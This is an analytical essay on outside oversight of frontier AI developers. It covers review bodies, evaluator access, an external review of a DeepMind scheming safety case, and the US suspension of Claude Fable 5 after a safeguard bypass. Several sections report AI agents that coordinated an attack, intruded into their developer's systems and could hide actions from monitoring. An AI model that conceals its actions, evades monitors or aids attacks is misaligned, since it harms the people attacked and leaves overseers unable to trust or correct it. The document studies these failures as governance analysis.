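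After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, investors and customers asked Anthropic whether the same could happen there. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it couldn't. This was good news for investors, but critics of the Trust could cite it too, because trustees who can't cause a sudden upheaval will also struggle to stop a release that management is determined to make.

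The argument in the listing documents is better. Anthropic describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and their votes protect the company from shareholders who want faster profits. That protection matters because Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with nearly $70 billion due within a year, and a long delay to a major model could make them much harder to pay for. The company has also warned investors that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, which should make it harder for them to complain if it does.

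Still, the founders made those commitments and have to meet them. Their promise to give away 80% of their wealth weakens their personal financial motive, but people who believe their company is good for the world may be just as reluctant to hold back its products.

Some override is reasonable, since trustees who choose their own successors can also use their power badly. The override would be safer if Anthropic published the exact thresholds and required substantial support from people who are neither founders nor employees.

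The documents also show that Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee. Stelling and colleagues had marked the company down for not having one. Its members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They could question a release much sooner than the trustees could replace a director, although neither is an AI specialist.

### What the Oversight Board can stop

Meta created the Oversight Board after a series of crises over what it allowed on its platforms. Users can appeal to the Board when they disagree with Meta's decision about a post, and Meta can refer cases itself. The Board chooses a small number of these cases to review, and Meta must follow its rulings on whether a post stays up. The Board also advises Meta on its wider policies. Meta has to respond to this advice publicly but doesn't have to follow it.

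Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust. It put in $130 million in 2019 and announced another $150 million in 2022. Meta can't take the money back after a ruling it dislikes, but it can decline to add more, so the Board is probably less secure when the fund is running low.

The Board has no power over product launches or over Meta's general direction. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. The Board couldn't block the changes, but in April it criticised the way Meta had made them and recommended that the company assess their effects.

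By July 2026 the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, according to Yoshino and Lemos, who are both members. By the Board's own count, Meta had adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. That is a respectable rate for advice, but it counts a minor change of wording the same as an expensive reform. The binding rulings are also an easy test of Meta's compliance, because restoring or removing one post costs it almost nothing, while postponing an important AI model could cost a developer far more.

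### What the Board's members propose for AI

Yoshino and Lemos responded to an essay in which Dario Amodei called for legislation and for stronger self-governance in the meantime. They consider Anthropic's Trust a real innovation but want AI companies to have a body that rules on specific decisions. Some of its rulings would bind the company, and the company would have to respond publicly to the rest. The body would control its own membership, draw members from many parts of the world, and have funding that the company couldn't withdraw.

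It would also need standards that the company can't change whenever they become inconvenient. The Oversight Board relies partly on international human rights law, but Yoshino and Lemos would also accept a charter or other commitment the company had made in advance. Finally, the body would publish its decisions with reasons, so outsiders could criticise them and the body could build on them in later cases.

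They acknowledge that moderating posts is different from governing AI, but argue that many of the structural principles carry over. They are probably right about funding, appointments and the duty to reply in public, since none of these depends on what the reviewer is judging. They don't say whether the body should approve releases beforehand, and prior approval would be much harder to copy from the Oversight Board.

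### From posts to releases

Members of the Oversight Board can read the main evidence, the post they are judging, though they may need Meta to explain how it applied its rules. A reviewer of an AI release, however, has to rely on the developer's test results and judge what a model might do for people who haven't used it yet. An Oversight Board for AI would therefore need far broader rights to information than judging a post requires.

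Mistakes also have different consequences. Meta can restore a post months after wrongly removing it. Some harm is permanent, for instance if the post was about an election that is now over, but the harm is usually limited. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't undo an attack already carried out with the model's help.

The Oversight Board can be effective while reviewing only a tiny sample of posts because its rulings are meant to influence how Meta treats the others. Sampling would work badly for dangerous models. In the earlier example with H = 40, if the strong reviewer judged one release in ten and the rest went ahead, the result would be −0.90 per model, only slightly better than −1.05 with no review. Published rulings might make developers more careful with the other nine, but major releases are too rare for precedent to build up quickly.

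A review body would also have trouble finding a suitable outside standard to apply. Human rights law has long weighed free expression against harm, but it gives little guidance on how much help with virology is too much. A company's own framework is more specific but much less stable. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between late February and early July 2026. The review body could judge each release under the version in force when training began, unless the newer one is stricter. This would let the company keep improving its framework without loosening the rules for a model already in development.

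A reviewer can usually explain a decision without revealing how to get past a model's safeguards, so secrecy is less of an obstacle than it seems. Anthropic's policy already provides for something similar. Outside reviewers see a nearly complete Risk Report and comment publicly on whether the company's redactions were justified.

The Oversight Board's method best suits disputes that have simple facts and need a quick, reasoned answer. Examples include whether a new version of a model, such as GPT-4 Turbo, needs review, whether the developer may withhold a document, and whether Anthropic's argument about its competitors is important enough to require the Trust's approval.

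## What outside evaluators are allowed to see

In 2026, several external evaluators tried out the kinds of access a review body might ask for. Some read only what a company had published, and others worked in its offices alongside its staff.

### Five levels of access

At the lowest level of access, an evaluator reads only published documents, such as a developer's safety framework and its reported test results. A careful reader may notice a danger that the developer's argument leaves out, but can't find a dangerous ability that appeared only in an unpublished test.

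The next level is access to the finished model, usually through the interface customers use. Evaluators can then test whether a persistent user can get around the model's safeguards. They learn much less about what the model could do without those safeguards, because a refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent doesn't show whether the model is able to explain it.

Evaluators need a version of the model without its safeguards to find dangerous abilities that its refusals would hide. METR (2026) used a "railfree" version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, along with its raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This access can't show whether a company monitors its own agents properly, which OpenAI failed to do in the Hugging Face incident.

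Access to internal records and staff can help evaluators find flaws in a developer's safeguards. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring system. The researchers could read code and documents and talk to some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. A short review also can't find flaws that engineers introduce after it ends.

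Records can also change an evaluator's view of a written argument. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which drew on non-public material, concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. METR (2026) also published an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

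At the highest level, evaluators have standing access like an employee's. They could spot a risk as it develops, such as a plan to restart a test days after it crashed a server. They could still miss a danger that shows up only in files they can't open. For example, Anthropic withholds customer data from its embedded evaluators, so they might not notice a customer using its models to prepare an attack.

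### Reviewing a safety case from the outside

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines a published safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by secretly working against its developer.

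The six reviewers had experience in system safety, AI governance and machine learning, though some had never worked on a safety case. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, which added up to roughly four months of full-time work for the group. They read the safety case, DeepMind's safety framework and a public summary of the model. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with them.

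Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and noted any concerns, which reduced the risk of groupthink. The team then worked out what the case was supposed to cover, wrote its own description of the system, and identified four ways the model might cause harm. Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, looked for flaws in every step, and then criticised each other's work. The team also wrote three "counter-cases" against relying on DeepMind's argument. Throughout, the reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that confirms it.

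Many of the gaps they found were basic. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make a decision about the model or had written it only as research. The case didn't define "severe harm", so they defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. It applied to "internal deployment", but DeepMind hadn't explained whether that meant a few teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It also didn't specify what would make its conclusion out of date, even though developers are trying to improve some of the abilities DeepMind assumed the model lacked.

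The reviewers also challenged DeepMind's assumption that people working under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. They cited a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. Their other main example, a 2012 software error at the trading firm Knight Capital, is weaker because its cost of more than $460 million is well below their own threshold for severe harm.

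These gaps show that the safety case was incomplete, but they don't show that the model was dangerous, because DeepMind may have had good answers in its files. The reviewers also held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, which is demanding if DeepMind meant the case as research. They praised the company for publishing an unusually clear argument, and they would have had little to review without it. Bloomfield helped develop the review method, so the team's favourable opinion of it deserves some caution.

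Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers tell reviewers what decision a safety case supports, define the harm it covers, and describe the system and the people overseeing it. Developers should also share their analysis of what could go wrong and say which parts of the argument they consider weakest. Reviewers should form their own opinion on these points before they read the developer's. If some evidence must stay confidential, the developer should say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, let trusted reviewers see it under controlled conditions.

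With closer contact, the team might have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing material before continuing. A review body with the power to hold up a release could insist on this. It would also need to start early, because this team's work, which was only one round of criticism, would take six people about three weeks full time.

### Six days at OpenAI

The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had much better access, but OpenAI controlled the scope and the evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research.

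On 29 July 2026 they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate about the agents, such as what instructions the agents had received and whether the agents had tried to conceal their actions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators read were from the last week of that period. The agreement excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned fixes. Anyone deciding whether OpenAI could safely resume such tests would have needed to know about most of these.

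Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, made a similar criticism in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. He thought the break-in at OpenAI probably mattered more than the part his colleague had investigated for judging both how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was dealing with it.

The investigators could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. They could request data but couldn't search the company's systems themselves. They couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. METR had wanted investigators to be able to run the models and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

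The original plan was for a two-day visit. OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators questioned how it had selected them, and OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them about 1,300. Cotra told reporters that the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they didn't understand how the agents had organised themselves until the last day. A report based on the first visit alone would probably have been wrong about important points.

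The investigators checked for missing records by picking 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A review body could use similar checks when it can't search a developer's files directly, although this one couldn't reveal events outside the agreed dates.

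The team had far too much material to read, so it relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that the team didn't catch for some time, and often accepted the attackers' view of events. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't rule out deliberate deception by the model.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators could describe the terms of their work, and they wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. OpenAI supported publication and said the collaboration set an important precedent.

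### Standing access at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. The first step in his plan was to have outside evaluators work permanently inside the companies. OpenAI promised something similar but had not presented its own plan by mid-October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

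Anthropic and OpenAI initially wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic became more open during the talks. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague.

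The evaluators can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture (technical design) of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has created two lower tiers of access for other organisations. Their terms differ as much on publication as on access. The table compares all three tiers with the two projects at OpenAI.

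| Arrangement | What evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, monitoring pilot | Code, documents and some technical staff, for three weeks | A broad summary, without independently disclosing what OpenAI removed |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face investigation | Records that OpenAI supplied and conversations with nine researchers, over six days | A full report after redactions, with a statement on whether anything important is missing |
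| Anthropic, first tier | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, second tier | More internal information | Findings without prior approval, and objections to redactions |
| Anthropic, third tier | Roughly what its own risk assessors see | Much the same as the second tier |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

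Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Unlike those examiners, METR's employees are not backed by an authority that can make Anthropic delay a release.

### Who chooses the evaluator

Developers choose their evaluators and often pay them. METR is partly an exception because it takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models, including about $400,000 worth for the Hugging Face investigation. It still needs the companies' permission to do much of its work. Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

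Wijk and colleagues say they knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident. They stand by their conclusions, but say this concern influenced some of their decisions while drafting the report and negotiating redactions. The concern is partly public-spirited, since fewer invitations would leave everyone less informed, but it still gives a company some influence over an evaluator it has never paid.

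Evaluators don't always lose access when they criticize a developer. METR published its negative review of Anthropic's risk report in May 2026, five months before Anthropic announced METR's new access. But outsiders can't tell how many other criticisms METR softened or left out.

Commercial evaluators have more to lose. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, so even a scrupulous evaluator at Faculty would know that a damaging report could hurt a valuable partnership. A panel advising California's governor has suggested that state officials might assign auditors to companies, which would at least stop developers from picking the most agreeable one.

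### Evidence without a verdict

An independent verification organisation is a government-licensed private assessor that checks AI systems or developers against set criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system to make these assessors less dependent on the companies they check.

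They compare the current market to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. Under their proposal, developers would pay into a compulsory fund, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the assessor. A developer could object if the assessor had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but couldn't choose a replacement. The administrator would pay assessors for completing agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults. Assessors couldn't sell the developer advice on fixing the problems they found.

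The assessor would write down its questions, methods and evidence requirements before testing began. An oversight body would check that the assessor wasn't asking for more than it needed. A developer that refused a request would have to offer an alternative, and an arbitrator could make a binding decision. The assessor could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues include this option so that a developer can't pass by withholding information.

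Kalkar and colleagues describe the assessors' findings as "evidence, not verdicts", which regulators, courts, insurers and customers would use to make their own decisions. The assessors would not decide whether a model could be released. Lawmakers, rather than assessors, would decide which risks matter enough for the government to act on, and a standards body would set the criteria for the assessments. The aim is partly to prevent a small group of experts with similar views from imposing its own priorities.

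This division makes sense for known risks but could be a problem for new ones. Few people writing criteria in early 2026 would have included a test for whether hundreds of isolated agents could build a message board and plan an attack together. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case also made some of their most useful criticisms by asking what it had left out. Kalkar and colleagues allow exploratory work, as long as the report separates it from the planned tests. Assessors could therefore report an unexpected danger and let a regulator or review body decide how much it matters.

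A more practical objection is that many of the necessary institutions, and reliable tests for many of the risks, don't exist yet. Kalkar and colleagues propose phasing in the requirements as the tests improve. They want assessors to look at everyday uses of AI as well as catastrophic risks. Two of them run a project that does this kind of testing, so their preference for a broad system may partly reflect their own work, but the case for separating payment from the choice of assessor doesn't depend on that preference.

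### What developers have reason to protect

Developers have good reasons to keep some information private. METR also works with OpenAI, Google and Meta, so an evaluator who learned how Anthropic designs its models could help a competitor, even by accident. Each person given access to internal systems is another target for hackers and foreign spies. Some findings, such as a precise account of how to get past a model's safeguards, could be dangerous if published.

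Anthropic used a version of the last argument in November 2026, when METR found, in a separate report, that the company's pace of AI development had roughly doubled in a year. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could also show others how to develop AI faster.

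That is a reasonable argument for keeping the details from the public, but a much weaker one for keeping them from a reviewer. METR had already seen much of the sensitive data. The FDA sees drug companies' trade secrets without publishing them. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, points out that outside experts can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property.

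Developers and evaluators have found ways to reduce the risk of leaks. During the monitoring pilot, OpenAI's staff accompanied the two researchers, who used company devices that never left the building. At Anthropic, confidentiality agreements bind METR's team, and METR colleagues working with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Kalkar and colleagues would add security checks on assessors and "data vaults", which let people examine files but limit copying. An assessor that mishandled secrets could lose its licence. The developer and the oversight body would get the full report, while the public would get a statement of what the assessor examined, the overall result and its limits.

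Information about a model's architecture is harder to handle, because it can be both a valuable secret and important evidence about risk. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the risk justifies it. But that leaves the company to judge whether the evidence matters, and it may miss a danger that an outsider would recognise. An arbitrator with the right security clearance could examine the disputed material and decide whether the reviewer needs it, and the release could wait for that decision.

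## The US government's suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. The government had never before used such controls to stop access to a commercial AI model already in public use. Officials acted about a day after Amazon warned them that its researchers had found a way past one of Fable's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the flaw was.

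### Three days on the market

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic released both on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

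Accounts differ on whether the government objected before the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government its plans several times without any objection. But the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* cites another Axios report that the administration had tried and failed to prevent the release.

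Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. On 11 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent what the researchers had found. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy raised the findings during a White House call about something else. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) gives a different account, in which Amazon was answering a government request for feedback.

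The next day, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. By Anthropic's account, they called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the flaw was minor. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order applied both inside the United States and abroad, and it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026).

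Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had turned off both models for everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Amodei realised the order meant taking the models offline, Lutnick told him that was the goal. A restriction on foreigners was an odd response to a flaw that Americans could exploit just as easily, but Lutnick had the power to impose it within hours.

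### What each side knew

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of the flaw. Amazon had told Anthropic about the flaw, according to Herrera and Nolan, and by that evening Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. But it didn't know why the government considered the flaw an emergency.

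A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials had asked the National Security Agency (NSA) about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". Officials may also have had an unstated reason. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though it was unclear how they had learned this. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access with the company, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

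| Subject | What the government had | What it told Anthropic | What Anthropic had |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw | Amazon's report and the NSA's view of it | That the flaw existed, with verbal evidence | Amazon's warning and what it believed was the same report |
| Fable's safeguards in general | Experience from testing them before the launch | No specific concern in the letter | Results from thousands of hours of testing by staff and outsiders |
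| Possible Chinese access | A suspicion, on unknown evidence | Nothing, according to Anthropic | A ban on use from China, and data on Fable's customers since its launch |

If the suspicion about China was an important reason for the order, Amodei spent the afternoon arguing about the wrong problem. Anthropic might also have been able to help by searching its records for the group if officials had told it what to look for. A government can have good reasons to protect its intelligence sources, but this one may have given up useful evidence by saying so little.

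### How serious the flaw was

Anthropic deliberately makes its safeguards block many harmless requests, which leaves a margin of safety around the dangerous ones. It argued that Amazon's researchers had bypassed the safeguards only within this margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models, including some from competitors, could find the same software vulnerabilities as Fable. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to show how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

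More than 80 security experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, according to the Miami Herald. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

The officials were less concerned about these particular vulnerabilities than about what else the model could do. One told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, so a gap in Fable's safeguards could expose abilities that weaker models lack. Anthropic had helped create this impression in April, when it introduced an earlier version of Mythos and argued that the model was too dangerous to release widely. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the security researcher Peter Girnus remarks that if a company keeps describing its product as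 a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

The officials could also point to separate work at the UK's AI Security Institute, where a researcher wrote on the day of the release that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported this but couldn't establish whether it had influenced the order. Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, which was compatible with the researcher's claim of progress towards one.

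On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right that Amazon's discovery added little danger by itself. But Anthropic did not show that a variation on the method would be equally harmless, and by 12 June officials had had only a day to check.

### What changed before the models returned

Senior technical staff from Anthropic went to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the exemption also covered foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic.

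The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which makes sense because the government knew who would be using it. It is harder to explain why the flaw in Fable's safeguards was a reason to withdraw Mythos 5, whose users were already supposed to have freer access. Officials had other worries about Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the government had approved 111 organisations for the earlier version and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

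To get Fable back, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and an older model answers the blocked requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but a US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and that the company had to make more. The heads of several agencies then gave their approval one by one. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

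The new classifier probably reduced the risk only slightly. The 99% figure measures protection against one known technique, and a determined attacker would look for another. If weaker models can already do what the technique made Fable do, an attacker who can't get past the classifier can use one of those instead. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users' complaints about restricted coding tasks and refusals to answer basic biology questions.

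Anthropic's other commitments may matter more. It promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and monitor reports of new ones around the clock. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreak severity. Their draft has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. With this scale on 12 June, officials and Anthropic could at least have argued about specific scores.

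### Whether officials should have acted first

A senior White House official called the export controls a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Another source told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had taken the problem seriously and moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

The officials had a reasonable case for a short suspension. If attackers were about to use Fable against banks or power grids, waiting for a full analysis could have allowed permanent damage, while Anthropic could turn a suspended model back on. Under the approval rule, even a small chance of very serious harm can justify stopping a release. Anthropic also stood to lose a lot of money and credibility from a withdrawal, so officials had reason to discount its assurances.

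This case gets weaker with time. Officials had about a day to act on Amazon's warning, but they kept the controls in place for 18 days and could have explained their concern in writing during that time. The long suspension harmed people who had done nothing wrong. When Fable disappeared, developers' automated work stopped halfway through, and companies rushed to switch to other models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The British MP Tom Tugendhat said that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. For two weeks, trusted organisations also couldn't use Mythos 5 to find and fix their own security flaws, so the order, which was meant to prevent cyberattacks, probably weakened some defences against them.

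The government had no published standard for when a jailbreak was serious enough to justify withdrawing a model. At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told members of Congress that the order had not gone through a review by several agencies and hadn't needed one. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). Other developers hadn't seen that evaluation, so they couldn't learn much from it.

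Anthropic also had no clear way to appeal. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Companies can expect more protection in some reviews of foreign purchases, where US courts have required the government to share its unclassified evidence.

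The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that one of the rules Lutnick cited deals with military-intelligence users from specified countries, such as Russia and China, but he applied the order to foreigners of every nationality. It is also unclear whether letting someone use a model over the internet counts as exporting it, because the user receives the model's answers but not the model. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order partly on this ground.

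Commerce officials were independent of Anthropic's management, but the administration was not neutral. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic was fighting that decision in court. David Sacks, a White House adviser who had often attacked Anthropic, denied that the dispute had influenced the order. He may have been right, but the government gave no written explanation, so nobody outside it could check. Publishing the reasons would have protected both the officials' reputation and Anthropic's interests.

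Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a research group, warned that the order could discourage AI developers from being open with the government. A power to reject can encourage disclosure when developers expect silence to count against them, but it can discourage disclosure when they expect an honest report of a minor flaw to get their product withdrawn the same day.

### What the June order allows

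Ten days before the suspension, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a gentler kind of review. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to develop a classified method for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can let the government examine these models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Fable came out a week into the 60 days, before this process existed.

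Under the order, officials may test a model that a developer offers them and tell the developer what they find. They may not require a developer to submit a model, and the order does not authorise them to delay a release until they approve it. Officials therefore have only the power to advise, and the default is release, so the developer may go ahead if the 30 days pass without an answer.

But this limit applies only to the powers created by that part of the order. Commerce could still use other legal powers to impose export controls, as it soon did. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary path. That threat gives voluntary requests some force, as in bank supervision, although bank supervisors usually work under published rules.

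The White House presented the voluntary framework to a small group of companies on 4 August and decided not to publish it. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but a source familiar with the briefing said it didn't clearly define either condition (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Officials from several agencies carry out the review. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a secure environment, log everyone who uses it and limit its own employees' access. The limit on employees' access is valuable because few reviewers have any control over internal deployment.

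The framework appears not to cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. Review before release matters most for these models because developers can't recall them afterwards. Many of the strongest also come from Chinese companies, which would have little reason to volunteer for an American review. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules for AI, objected to the secrecy too, arguing that a rulebook can't protect the public if only the companies have read it.

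### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI went through an improvised version of this review in June. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the launch to a small group of partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before release.

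OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies while it continued testing. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each company, though OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their names with the government. OpenAI said such a process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer systems. It had accepted the limits because it saw them as the fastest route to a wider release, which followed in July.

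The government in effect attached a condition to OpenAI's release without ordering anything. This did much less harm than suspending Fable, because nobody had yet built their work around the new model. It also gave officials time to look for problems while the model had few users. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models, so its agreement is weak evidence that it felt free to refuse.

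Officials also reviewed GPT-6 Astra, the model whose training OpenAI had partly paused. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level for cyberattacks and described the safeguards OpenAI had added. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI planned to limit access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

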